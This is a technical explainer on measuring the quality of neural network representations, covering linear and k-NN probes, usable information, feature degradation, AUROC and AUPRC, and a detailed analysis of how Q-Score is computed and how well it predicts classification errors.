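# Measuring the quality of learned representations: Q-Score, prediction depth and related diagnostics

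## Representations, and what it means for one to be good

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an answer by computing intermediate lists of numbers. Each list is a *representation* of the input, also called its features or its embedding. If the features separate cats from dogs well, a very simple final step can name the animal, but no final step can recover a difference the features have lost. Researchers have therefore proposed numerical measures of how good a representation is, many of which need no labels. Engineers would like to use them to choose among published networks, or to notice when further training has damaged one. Whether that works depends first on which of at least three meanings of "good" is intended.

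### From pixels to an answer

An image classifier starts from pixel values and computes in layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the numbers it receives, applies a simple nonlinear step (often replacing every negative number with zero) and passes the result on. In *Guillotine Regularization*, Bordes, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) write this as $H_\ell = f^{(\ell)}(H_{\ell-1})$, where $H_0$ is the image and $H_\ell$ is the representation at layer $\ell$. In ResNet-50, a standard image network, the last representation before the output is a list of 2,048 numbers.

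The final step is usually a single linear layer, the *head*. For each class, it multiplies every number in the representation by a weight and adds up the results, and the network predicts the class with the largest total. Everything before the head is the *feature extractor*, also called the encoder or backbone. The division matters because a wrong answer may come from features that lack what the task needs or from a head that gives good features the wrong weights.

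### Training with and without labels

In supervised training, people supply the correct label for each image, and an algorithm adjusts the weights of the extractor and head together until the network's answers match the labels. *Self-supervised learning* (SSL) uses no labels and instead creates a training task from the data. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method called SimCLR, which takes a batch of images and makes two altered copies of each by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring. Training then makes the network's outputs for the two copies of an image more similar to each other and less similar to its outputs for the other images in the batch.

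SimCLR applies this matching task to the output of a small extra network, the *projector*, which sits on top of the feature extractor and compresses its output, the representation, to 128 numbers. After training, engineers discard the projector and use the layer below it, which performs much better. Bordes and colleagues found gaps of up to about 30 percentage points in accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Chen and colleagues suspected that the projector discards information irrelevant to the matching task, and they tested this by rotating images and training a small classifier to recover the rotation. The classifier was right 67.6% of the time using the representation but only 25.6% using the projector's output, where guessing gives 25%. Xue, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Benefits of Projection Head for Representation Learning*, give a theoretical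 account for simple linear models, in which deeper layers weight features increasingly unequally and so become more specialised.

"The representation" normally means the output of the feature extractor, with the projector removed, in an SSL network and the output of the layer just before the head in a supervised network. Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026) use both conventions to compare 260 vision models in *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning*.

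### Probes, and what they miss

*Test accuracy* is the share of correct answers on images kept out of training. An SSL network has no head that names classes, so researchers add a simple classifier afterwards, called a probe. For a *linear probe*, they freeze the feature extractor, compute representations for a set of labelled images, and train one linear layer on those representations. A *k-NN probe* needs no training and labels a test image by a vote among the k training images whose representations are closest to its own. *Self-Supervised Learning with a Multi-Task Latent Space Objective* (2026) follows the common practice of measuring closeness by cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths, and reporting the better result of k = 10 and k = 20.

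Linear and k-NN probes can each miss label information that the other recovers. For example, a representation might have two coordinates, each either +1 or −1, with the label "cat" when the signs agree and "dog" when they differ. A k-NN probe recovers the label, but a linear probe fails because no straight line separates the two classes. In another representation, one coordinate might give the label while several hundred larger ones record lighting and background. A linear probe can give the irrelevant coordinates zero weight, but a k-NN probe includes them when it computes distances, so the nearest neighbours will be pictures with similar lighting.

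On real features, k-NN and linear probes often agree. *Less Is More* (2026), a study of satellite imagery, ranked its training sets in largely the same order with either probe. But *DINO-MX* (2025) reports that k-NN outperformed linear probing by 10–25% on two sets of medical images, and interprets this as a sign of complex nonlinear structure in the features. That may be right, but a poorly fitted linear probe would produce the same gap.

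A linear probe's score also depends on how many labels it is trained on. In *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition*, Dubois, Hashimoto and Liang (2023) split the error of an SSL network with its probe into four parts, which come from the limits of the architecture, features that a linear classifier cannot use, the probe's finite training data and the extractor's finite training data. Across 169 models, they found that the part from the probe's finite data had become the largest. The number of labels can also change which model scores higher. With all the ImageNet labels, a model trained by the SSL method SwAV scored 76% and one trained by another method, MSN, scored 74%. With the same features but only three labelled images per class, SwAV scored 37% and MSN scored 63%.

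Even the method used to fit the probe can affect the results. Arputharaj and colleagues fitted theirs by least squares and found that one geometric measure, the condition number, correlated with accuracy on several datasets. Most of those correlations disappeared when they switched to a k-NN probe. The condition number affects how well least squares works, so the correlations had reflected the fitting method more than the features.

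Test accuracy has a larger gap because it depends only on final answers. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw identical pictures of a skull. People bred one by repeatedly selecting images they liked, and ordinary training produced the other. The networks are small enough to draw what every internal unit computes, and the two sets of drawings look nothing alike. The bred network has units that control meaningful parts of the image, while the trained one splits the same regularities into scattered, tangled pieces. This establishes that identical outputs can come from very different representations, though it is a toy setting and how far it carries over to large networks is an open question.

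### Three meanings of "good"

The weakest requirement for a representation is that it contain information about the task. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) use the example of encrypted messages to explain why this is not enough. An intercepted message contains the enemy's plans in full, and someone with unlimited computing power could extract them, but to anyone else the message looks like noise.

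A more practical demand is that the information be *easy to read out*, which only makes sense relative to some class of readers. Xu and colleagues fix a family of permitted classifiers and define the usable information that a representation $Z$ gives about a label $Y$ as a difference between two losses:

$$\text{usable information} = L_{\text{without}} - L_{\text{with}}.$$

Here $L_{\text{with}}$ is the lowest average loss that any classifier in the family can reach when predicting $Y$ given $Z$, and $L_{\text{without}}$ is the lowest it can reach without $Z$. If the family contains every possible classifier, the result is Shannon's mutual information, the standard measure of how much information is present, whether or not it is easy to use. In the two-coordinate example above, with equally common sign patterns, the mutual information is one bit, but the information usable by logistic regression,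 a standard linear classifier, is zero. The distinction between present and usable information also explains why depth helps. A layer cannot add information about the label that the pixels lacked, but it can turn the information they contain into a form that a linear head can use.

The third meaning concerns *which* features the answer depends on. A *core feature* defines the class and stays predictive when conditions change. A *shortcut* predicts the label in the training data but not in the conditions that matter. The usual illustration is Waterbirds, a set of composite pictures used in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022). The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background matches the bird in 4,555 of the 4,795 training images. A linear probe on features that recorded only the background would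 score about 95% on similar images but fail on a duck in a forest. A network may also contain both kinds of feature while its head relies on the background, in which case the representation is better than the network's answers suggest.

### Degradation needs a reference

A representation shows *degradation* when its features contain less task-relevant information than those of a stated reference network, or when a classifier can read that information out less easily. The reference is often the same network earlier in training. For example, a linear-probe accuracy of 70% is a decline if the network previously reached 80%, but an improvement if it previously reached 60%.

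Accuracy alone cannot show whether a representation is good. In a hypothetical example, a network classifies 100 test photographs, 50 of cats and 50 of dogs, using a single feature for ear shape: +1 for pointed ears and −1 for floppy ones. Its head classifies an image as a cat when the feature is above zero, and gets 90 right. Further training on another task then adds 2 to the feature for every image. Pointed ears now give 3 and floppy ears 1, so the old head classifies every image as a cat and accuracy falls to 50%. The feature still separates cats from dogs as well as before, and a new linear probe with its threshold at 2 gets 90 right again.

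If the further training replaces the ear feature with a grass feature that gives the right answer for 95% of these photographs, accuracy rises to 95%. A linear probe trained and tested on similar photographs also reaches 95%, so neither result reveals that the ear feature is gone. The loss becomes visible only on photographs where grass is equally common behind cats and dogs. If ear shape works as well there as before, the reference network still gets 90% and the altered one gets 50%, which is chance.

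*Continual learning* trains one network on several tasks in turn, and accuracy on the earlier tasks tends to collapse. The network may have lost information it needs for those tasks, or it may still hold that information in a form its old head cannot use. In *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (2022), accuracy on a first task fell from 85% to 63% after training on a second, but the accuracy of a freshly trained linear probe fell by only 5.7%. *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting* (2023) uses "feature forgetting" only for the loss that a new head does not recover. That loss can be substantial. In *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026), a network's accuracy on its first task fell from 54.8% to zero, and a new head brought it back to 41.5%. *Lost or Hidden?* (Filus,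 Corizzo and colleagues, 2026) studies forgetting below the level of whole tasks. It fits a linear map from the new representations back to the old ones to separate information that has only moved from information that a linear map can no longer recover.

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) shows that good accuracy can hide a problem. The paper compares two ways of adapting pretrained networks to new tasks, training only a new head and fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights. Fine-tuning was more accurate on images like those used for the adaptation, averaging 85% against 83%, but less accurate on images from a different source, at 59% against 66%. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to fine-tuning shifting the features of familiar inputs much more than those of unfamiliar ones, so that the head fits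 only the shifted features. The accuracy figures alone are not enough to determine how much of the lost accuracy a new head could recover.

How good a representation is judged to be also depends on the probe used to evaluate it. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) shows that two representations can differ for a restricted class of predictors and be equivalent for a more flexible one. A claim that a representation has degraded therefore has to specify the task, the probe and the reference network.

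### One example, one layer, one model

Measures of quality also differ in what they apply to. Q-Score and prediction depth are computed for a single example. Q-Score summarises how strongly certain informative features stand out, and prediction depth is the layer at which a k-NN probe settles on the network's final answer. Probe accuracy, effective rank and intrinsic dimension are computed for one layer on a given dataset. The last two describe roughly how many directions or coordinates a set of representations occupies. Studies that compare networks usually use one of these layer values to represent the whole model.

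That substitution can mislead, because the best layer depends on the task. Bordes and colleagues trained a network to predict the rotation of objects in computer-generated scenes and then probed every layer. Rotation was easiest to read from the last layer, but the position of the lamp was easiest to read three to five layers earlier.

A score validated on single examples needs separate evidence before it is used to compare models. For instance, a score might run from 1 to 5 on network A's images and from 6 to 10 on network B's, with higher-scoring images more often classified correctly within each network. If A is right 80% of the time and B 60%, the average score ranks B above A even though A is more accurate. Similarly, a measure tested only on ranking models may not predict which images a given model will get wrong, so that use needs its own evidence.

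### Spearman correlation, AUROC and AUPRC

The appropriate test depends on the unit being compared. For whole models, researchers commonly use *Spearman correlation*, which measures how closely two quantities agree on the order of the models. It runs from −1 (exactly opposite orders) through 0 (no tendency either way) to +1 (the same order). Without ties it equals $1 - 6\sum d^2 / (n(n^2-1))$, where $n$ is the number of models and $d$ is the difference between a model's two ranks. If a measure ranks five models 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and accuracy ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, the squared differences sum to 4 and the correlation is 0.8. Because the formula uses only ranks, the relation between the two quantities need not be linear.

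For single examples the usual question is whether a score separates two groups, say images that a probe classifies correctly (the "positives") and images that it gets wrong. Here are five images, sorted from the highest score to the lowest:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe's answer | correct | correct | wrong | correct | wrong |
| Share correct so far | 1/1 | 2/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 3/5 |

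*AUROC* is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. The positive example scores higher in five of the six pairs here, so AUROC is 0.83. Random scoring gives 0.5, whatever the mix of positives and negatives.

*AUPRC*, the area under the precision-recall curve, is based on precision, the share of positives among the images above a given cut-off. A common way to compute it is to average the precision at each positive, which here gives (1 + 1 + 0.75)/3, or 0.92. This is higher than 0.83, but the two figures have different baselines. A random score gets an AUPRC equal to the share of positives (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015, *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*), which is 0.6 for data with this mix and 0.09 for data with one positive to ten negatives.

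The reason is visible in a pair of formulas from McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*:

$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}[\text{FPR}(t)], \qquad \text{AUPRC} = 1 - P(\text{negative}) \cdot \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\text{FPR}(t)}{P(\text{score} > t)}\right].$$

Here $t$ is the score of a randomly drawn positive, and FPR is the share of negatives that score above $t$. If scores are random, negatives score above any threshold as often as images in general do, so the fraction is 1 and AUPRC equals one minus the share of negatives.

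Because of the division in the second formula, mistakes near the top of the list also lower AUPRC more. For example, if five images are ordered wrong, correct, correct, wrong, correct, swapping either the first two or the last two raises AUROC from 0.33 to 0.50. Swapping the first two raises AUPRC from 0.59 to 0.76, while swapping the last two raises it only to 0.64. Saito and Rehmsmeier recommend precision-recall plots when positives are rare. McDermott and colleagues argue that the choice should depend instead on whether mistakes at high scores matter more.

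*Measuring Self-Supervised Representation Quality for Downstream Classification using Discriminative Features* (Kalibhat, Narang and colleagues, 2022), which introduced Q-Score, reports both figures for how well the score separates correct from incorrect answers. With correct answers as the positives, an AUPRC of 0.91 is barely above chance if a probe is right on 90% of images, but excellent if it is right on 10%.

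## How Q-Score is computed

Kalibhat and colleagues developed Q-Score (AAAI 2024) to predict, without labels, which images a linear probe would misclassify. In ResNets trained with eight self-supervised methods, they found that most values in each representation are close to zero and a few are much larger. In SimCLR's representations of ImageNet images, some of these large values were visibly higher, on average, for images that a probe classified correctly. Q-Score measures how large these values are for a single image. It distinguishes correct classifications from incorrect ones with an AUROC between 57% and 73%, depending on the network and dataset.

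### From activations to a score

The method treats each coordinate of the representation as a separate feature. Here $h_{ij}$ is the value of feature $j$ in image $i$, $r$ is the number of features and $N$ is the number of images. The calculation has five steps.

1. Divide each representation by its length, so that its squared values add up to 1. Doubling every value in a representation then makes no difference to the score.
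2. Find the mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of the $r$ values in image $i$'s representation. Feature $j$ is *highly active* in that image if $h_{ij} > \mu_i + 4\sigma_i$. Let $L_i$ be the set of features that pass.
3. For each feature, compute $A_j$, the percentage of images in which it is highly active:
$$A_j = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\,j \in L_i\,].$$
4. Rank the features by $A_j$ and keep those between the 50th and 95th percentiles. These are the *discriminative features*, and $D$ is the set of them.
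5. Take the features that are in $D$ and also highly active in image $i$, and average how far they stand above the mean:
$$Q_i = \frac{1}{|L_i \cap D|}\sum_{j \in L_i \cap D} (h_{ij} - \mu_i).$$

The threshold in step 2 compares a feature with the other features in the same image, without accounting for how active that feature usually is in other images. Kalibhat and colleagues chose the multiplier 4 by experiment.

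Computing Q-Score requires no labels, but choosing $D$ requires a collection of images. The paper's main analysis used the training set of ImageNet-1K, the 1,000-class version of ImageNet. Each image gets its own Q-Score, but that score also depends on the other images used to choose $D$.

### Why the method drops both tails

To find out what individual features respond to, Kalibhat and colleagues looked at the images in which each feature is highly active, with heatmaps of the regions that activate it. Feature 98 of their SimCLR network responds to stripes, an important property of zebras. Another feature responds to daisies, and another to lionfish. All three rank in the middle by $A_j$, and the middle-ranked features that the paper illustrates are highly active in more than 80% of the images of particular classes.

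A feature at the bottom of the ranking is highly active in very few images. It probably encodes something peculiar to those images, which would not help a classifier recognise a class. A feature at the top is highly active in many images from many classes, so it probably encodes something general, such as a common texture or colour, which does little to help a classifier tell classes apart.

The "moderate" share of images in the middle of the ranking is small. In the paper's chart for six SSL models, an image has at most about 12 highly active features on average. With 2,048 features in total, the average feature is therefore highly active in at most about 0.6% of images. For comparison, a feature that responded to every zebra and nothing else would be highly active in about 0.1% of images, since zebras are one of 1,000 classes.

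This makes the lower cut-off sensitive to the mix of images. In a wildlife collection where one species appears in one photograph in 10,000, a perfect detector for that species would have an $A_j$ of 0.01% and could easily fall below the median. The method would then discard the detector as too rare, even though a classifier needs it to recognize the species.

Because the cut-offs are percentiles, $D$ contains about 45% of the features in any network, or roughly 920 out of 2,048. Ties aside, a network with random weights would have a $D$ of about the same size, so the number of discriminative features doesn't measure how good the features are.

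### Testing the selected features

Kalibhat and colleagues tested the selection by training linear probes on ImageNet-1K with only part of each representation. They varied the number of selected features by raising the lower percentile limit from 0 and reducing the upper one from 100. They compared each selected set with random sets of the same size, averaged over four draws. The selected features gave higher accuracy than the random ones for all eight SSL methods. Removing up to 40% of the features by this selection lowered accuracy only slightly.

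They also tested the tails of the ranking directly, using a network trained with the self-supervised method MoCo on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Feature sets from the middle of the ranking did better than sets that began at the bottom or ended at the top, until more than 60% of the features were removed.

The 40% figure on its own is weak evidence that the selected features are special, because wide layers tend to be redundant. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, trained linear probes on random subsets of features from networks trained on ImageNet with labels. With a random 20% of a ResNet-50's features, accuracy on CIFAR-10, a ten-class set of small photographs, came within 5% of the accuracy with all of them. Redundancy depended heavily on the task. The ResNet-50 could lose a random 90% of its features and keep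 90% of its accuracy on CIFAR-10, but on a set of 102 kinds of flower it could lose only 20% of its features and keep that share of its accuracy. The evidence for the choice of $D$ is therefore the selected features' advantage over random sets of equal size.

Q-Score also uses fewer features than the sets that reach near-full accuracy in the test. Those sets keep at least 60% of the features, while Q-Score's range, from the 50th to the 95th percentile, keeps only 45%. A probe restricted to this range loses some accuracy, though it still does better than one restricted to a random set of the same size.

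Kalibhat and colleagues suggest tuning the percentile range for each model and dataset. If an engineer does this by comparing probe accuracies, which requires labels, the resulting score is no longer label-free.

### A worked example

Suppose $k$ of a representation's 100 coordinates are equally active, all $k$ belong to $D$, and the rest are zero. After normalisation, each active coordinate equals $1/\sqrt{k}$.

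| Active coordinates ($k$) | Value of each | Threshold | Q-Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.408 | 0.990 |
| 2 | 0.707 | 0.410 | 0.693 |
| 5 | 0.447 | 0.412 | 0.425 |
| 6 | 0.408 | 0.412 | undefined |
| 10 | 0.316 | 0.411 | undefined |

For $k = 2$, the mean of the 100 values is 0.014, so Q is 0.707 − 0.014 = 0.693. With ten active coordinates, none reaches the threshold, so $L_i \cap D$ is empty and the formula divides by zero. The formula also divides by zero when an image has highly active features but none of them is in $D$. Scoring every image requires an added rule for these cases, such as setting Q to zero.

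The threshold hardly moves from row to row because normalisation ties the mean and standard deviation together: $\mu_i^2 + \sigma_i^2 = 1/r$. What changes is the height of the active coordinates, which have to share a fixed total. In general the mean is $\sqrt{k}/r$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{r-k}/r$, so an active coordinate passes if

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}} > \frac{\sqrt{k}}{r} + \frac{4\sqrt{r-k}}{r}.$$

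Multiplying by $r\sqrt{k}$ and moving $k$ to the left gives $r - k > 4\sqrt{k(r-k)}$, which simplifies to $r > 17k$, so fewer than 1 in 17 coordinates may be active. When this condition holds, the score is $1/\sqrt{k} - \sqrt{k}/r$, which falls as $k$ rises. Other things equal, an image therefore gets a higher Q-Score when its activity is concentrated in fewer coordinates, whatever the features mean.

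A similar limit applies to real activations, which are not all equal. *Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* (2023) gives Cantelli's inequality, under which the chance that a quantity lies at least $m$ standard deviations above its mean is at most $1/(m^2+1)$. For $m = 4$ that is 1/17, so at most 120 of the 2,048 features in a ResNet-50 representation can be highly active, however the values are spread. The observed averages of a dozen or fewer are far below this limit.

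With unequal values, many more coordinates can be nonzero as long as few stand out. If 99 of the 100 coordinates have the same value and the last has twice that value, they normalise to 0.099 and 0.197. The threshold is 0.139, so the larger coordinate passes easily. But Q is only 0.098, because the other 99 coordinates account for most of the vector's length. A low score can therefore come from widespread background activity as well as from several features with similarly high values.

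Because Q is an average, it does not reflect how many discriminative features an image has. In the row for $k = 5$, the score is 0.425 whether all five active features belong to $D$ or only one does. The average can even rise when a feature weakens. Suppose two features in $D$ have the values 0.900 and 0.436 and the rest are zero. Both pass the threshold of 0.410, and Q is 0.655. If the weaker one falls to 0.400, normalisation raises the stronger one to 0.917, only the stronger one passes the threshold, and Q rises to 0.903. Yet the image's representation has barely changed and, if anything, now provides less evidence about its content.

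Kalibhat and colleagues intended the score to favour concentration. An earlier version of their paper divided the average activation of the highly active discriminative features by the sum of the absolute values of the whole representation. They explained the division as a way to promote sparsity, meaning representations with few large values. That formula gives $1/k$ in the example above, so it favours concentration even more steeply. The final version subtracts the mean instead. If no value is negative, the sum is $r$ times the mean, so the earlier formula takes the ratio of the same two quantities whose difference the final one takes, up to the factor $r$.

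### What the formula takes for granted

Q-Score assumes that useful features have large positive values and that the rest are near zero. ResNets fit this assumption because they replace negative values with zero before the representation layer. *Vision transformers*, which cut an image into patches and process the patches as a sequence, have no such step there. Kalibhat and colleagues excluded vision transformers because their representations need not be sparse, and a strongly negative value can be as closely connected with a class as a strongly positive one. Step 2 counts a feature as highly active only if it is above the mean, so a feature at −0.9 would never count.

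Some vision transformers also have a few feature dimensions with exceptionally large values, which would disrupt the calculation. *DINOv3* (2025), which describes a large self-supervised vision transformer, reports such dimensions and finds that their values stay high across different images. Suppose one such coordinate has the value 0.95 in every image of the 100-coordinate example. No other coordinate could then exceed 0.312, which is well below the threshold. The outlier itself would be excluded from $D$ as too common, so no image would have a score. The final normalisation layer of *DINOv3* learns to shrink these dimensions, so the damage would depend on whether one takes the features before or after that layer.

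A second assumption is that single coordinates are meaningful. They may not be, since a network can spread a concept over several coordinates, none of which passes the threshold alone. Kalibhat and colleagues give examples of pairs of features that correspond to a concept only together. To check how much this matters, they compared discriminative features with the same number of *principal components*, new axes that each mix all the original coordinates and are chosen to capture as much of the variation in the data as possible. Linear probes did about equally well on both until 40% of the dimensions had been removed. Heatmaps for the two also highlighted the same parts of the images.

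They call this a partial validation, which seems right. Equal accuracy shows that the selected coordinates keep most of what a linear classifier can use, but not that each coordinate has its own meaning. Nanda and colleagues found that even random subsets of coordinates closely follow the principal components once they include more than about 20% of the layer. A linear probe can also combine coordinates, so rotating the axes changes which values pass Q-Score's threshold without changing what the probe can learn.

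Later work by the paper's first author adds to this doubt. In *Interpreting Visual Representations and Mitigating their Failures*, Kalibhat (2024) used captions of highly activating images to describe features in words, and reports that individual features explain less than 20% of the representation space in state-of-the-art models. Groups of features were easier to interpret. $D$ makes up 45% of all features, so if the 20% figure carries over to the networks behind Q-Score, more than half of the features in $D$ have no clear meaning on their own. Such features can still be useful to a classifier, so this is stronger evidence against the idea that features match recognizable things like zebra stripes than against the score as a predictor.

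Finally, $D$ is specific to one network and one dataset. Feature 98 responds to stripes in a particular SimCLR network, but the 98th coordinate of another network could represent anything. The scores also need not share a scale across networks. With the earlier formula on ImageNet-100, SimCLR's scores ranged from about 0.05 to 0.20 and MoCo's from about 0.01 to 0.07.

The same difficulty arises when further training changes a single network. An engineer can keep the old $D$, but its features may no longer respond to the same things. Computing a new $D$ avoids that problem, but then the scores before and after the training are averages over different features, so a rise or fall may come from the change in features.

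## How well Q-Score predicts errors

An earlier version of the Q-Score paper, *Understanding Representation Quality in Self-Supervised Models* (Kalibhat, Narang and colleagues, 2022), states that the score "can reliably predict" whether a linear probe is likely to misclassify an image. It supports this with an AUPRC of 91.45% on ImageNet-100 and 78.78% on ImageNet-1K. A random ranking would also get a high AUPRC, because the probes classify most of these images correctly.

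### The main test

The final version of the paper covers eight self-supervised methods: SimCLR, SwAV, MoCo, BYOL, DINO, SimSiam, VICReg and Barlow Twins. For each network, Kalibhat and colleagues measured how well ranking images by Q-Score separated those that a linear probe classified correctly from those it misclassified. AUROC was between 57% and 65% on ImageNet-1K and between 62% and 73% on ImageNet-100, compared with 50% for a random ranking.

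For three cases, the table lists the AUPRC next to the probe's accuracy, which is the AUPRC a random ranking would get. All figures are percentages. For ImageNet-1K, the AUROC column gives the range across all eight networks.

| Network and dataset | AUROC | AUPRC | Probe accuracy (AUPRC of a random ranking) | Gain over random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BYOL, ImageNet-1K | 57–65 | 78.78 | 69.14 | 9.64 |
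| DINO, ImageNet-1K | 57–65 | 76.68 | 75.52 | 1.16 |
| BYOL, ImageNet-100 (earlier formula) | 71.8 | 91.0 | 80.88 | 10.1 |

BYOL has the best AUPRC on ImageNet-1K, at 78.78%. DINO's is only two points lower, but nearly all of it comes from the probe being right three times out of four. The last row is less certain than the others because its AUPRC comes from an earlier version of the paper and its accuracy from the final one, and the two versions may not have used the same network.

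DINO's result is worse than its AUROC of 57% suggests. If the scores of correctly and incorrectly classified images followed two bell curves of equal width, that AUROC would give an AUPRC of about 80% at DINO's accuracy. The actual AUPRC is 76.68%, so an unusually large share of DINO's mistakes must be among its highest-scoring images, where mistakes lower AUPRC most. An engineer relying on the score would be least likely to check these images.

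These comparisons assume that the curves and the accuracies come from the same validation images. The final version does not name the split used for its curves, but the earlier version used the 5,000 validation images of ImageNet-100. If the curves came from training images instead, the probe would probably have been right more often, and the gain over a random ranking would be smaller.

Suppose, hypothetically, that Q-Score predicts a probe's errors with an AUROC of 65%, the probe is right on 69% of images, and the scores again follow two equal bell curves. Accuracy would then be about 78% on the higher-scoring half of the images and about 60% on the lower-scoring half. Because the probe is still right on most low-scoring images, treating every low score as a sign of an error would be wrong more often than right.

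"Reliably" can therefore only mean that the tendency appears in all eight networks. Errors are more common among images with low scores, so the scores could be useful for choosing which images people label or inspect first. But the tendency is too weak to show that the network has represented a particular image badly.

### Which part of the formula matters

The earlier formula from Kalibhat and colleagues divides the average activation of the highly active discriminative features by the sum of absolute values. They also tested the numerator and denominator separately on ImageNet-100. The table gives AUROC in percent.

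| Network | Full score | Average activation alone | Sum alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 74.0 | 72.8 | 59.4 |
| BYOL | 71.8 | 68.9 | 59.4 |
| MoCo | 64.9 | 61.3 | 60.8 |
| SwAV | 62.1 | 60.3 | 60.4 |

The Q-Score paper reports that the separate parts of the score predict errors significantly less well than the full score. That is true of the sum for SimCLR and BYOL, but the average activation alone comes within 1.2 points of the full score for SimCLR and 1.8 for SwAV. In SimCLR and BYOL, most of the score's predictive power comes from how strongly a few features respond, and accounting for the rest of the representation adds little. For MoCo and SwAV, the two parts do about equally well, and neither does much better than chance.

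This test omits a more important comparison, with the same average taken over all of an image's highly active features, whether or not they belong to the discriminative set. If that average predicted errors as well, the ranking and percentile cut-offs would be unnecessary for this purpose, even though the selected features are better probe inputs than random ones.

### Networks trained with labels

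Kalibhat and colleagues also computed Q-Score for ordinary and *adversarially robust* versions of two supervised networks, a ResNet-18 on ImageNet-100 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K. A robust network has trained on images with small changes chosen to cause mistakes, so such changes affect its answers less.

| Network | AUROC (%) | AUPRC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet-100 | 58.72 | 89.35 |
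| ResNet-18, ImageNet-100, robust | 62.79 | 89.86 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-1K | 54.45 | 71.57 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-1K, robust | 57.80 | 73.67 |

On ImageNet-1K, the ordinary supervised network scores lower than all eight self-supervised networks. Kalibhat and colleagues suggest that the properties Q-Score measures may be prominent mainly in self-supervised networks. Q-Score assumes that single features correspond to recognisable things, and they relate the better results for robust networks to earlier findings that this correspondence is closer in such networks.

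The AUPRC figures are hard to interpret because a random ranking's AUPRC is about equal to the network's accuracy, which the paper does not give. A ResNet-50 trained with labels usually gets about 76% on ImageNet-1K. If this one did, Q-Score's AUPRC of 71.57% would be worse than random, even though its AUROC is slightly above chance. The difference in AUPRC between the ordinary and robust versions is also ambiguous, since robust training usually lowers accuracy. The chance level of AUROC does not depend on accuracy, and the robust versions score three to four points higher on it.

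An AUROC of 54% is of little use for finding an ordinary classifier's mistakes, and the classifier already provides a better-established signal. Its output layer turns the class totals into probabilities, and the probability of the chosen class is the network's *confidence*. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, used confidence as the standard score when they compared 523 ImageNet classifiers. In their example, a ResNet-18 correctly classifies about 95% of CIFAR-10 test images. If we discard the fifth of the images with the lowest confidence, it correctly classifies about 99.5% of the rest. CIFAR-10 is much easier than ImageNet, so this result cannot be compared directly with Q-Score's, but it shows how much a good ranking of errors can help.

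Confidence can also rank errors badly, but a little tuning often fixes this. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) tested more than 20 ways of computing confidence from the class totals of 84 ImageNet classifiers. After tuning, confidence ranked errors about equally well in classifiers with similar accuracy, including some where it had ranked them very poorly before. The best method needed, on average, less than one labelled image per class for tuning.

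### Alternatives that need no labels

A self-supervised network has no class probabilities until someone trains a probe on it. After that, the probe's confidence is also available, but Kalibhat and colleagues do not report how well it ranks the same images. The case for Q-Score is therefore strongest before anyone has collected labels, when the alternatives are other label-free scores. The simplest of these is the *embedding norm*, the length of the vector that the network produces for an image.

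Q-Score cannot use this length because it first rescales every representation to length 1, but the length may be informative. *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning* (Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues, 2025) explains why training affects the lengths of vectors even when a self-supervised method compares only their directions, as many do. The quickest way to turn one vector towards another is to move it at right angles to itself, which also makes it longer. For example, a vector of length 5 that moves by 1 at right angles ends up with length √26, or about 5.1. Kinds of images that are common in the training data receive more of these steps, so their vectors tend to be longer. The effect is imperfect because all images share the same network weights, so an update for one image also changes the vectors of others.

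Draganov and colleagues tested how embedding norm relates to accuracy in SimCLR and SimSiam networks. They divided images into 20 groups by embedding norm and measured the accuracy of a k-NN probe in each group. Accuracy rose steadily with the norm on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100. People also agreed more about the labels of CIFAR-10 images with larger embedding norms. However, the study gives no AUROC, and accuracy can rise steadily across groups even when the norms of correctly and incorrectly classified images overlap heavily. The study also concerns the vectors used in the matching task, whereas Q-Score uses the layer below the projector.

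Park, Julistiono and colleagues (2023), in *Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation for Embedding Models*, report numbers that are easier to compare. They trained ResNets with SimCLR, BYOL and MoCo on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, then trained a linear classifier for every pair of classes. An image's *reliability* is the average quality of the predictions for it. CIFAR-10 has 45 pairs of classes, and each image is used in the nine that include its class.

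Researchers used Kendall's tau to measure how well several label-free scores ranked images by reliability. Tau is the share of image pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in the opposite order. The norm's tau was positive in all 12 combinations of method, network and dataset when prediction quality was measured by the Brier score, a squared error between predicted probabilities and the true label. But it ranged from 0.02 for one BYOL network size to 0.33 for one MoCo network size, both on CIFAR-10.

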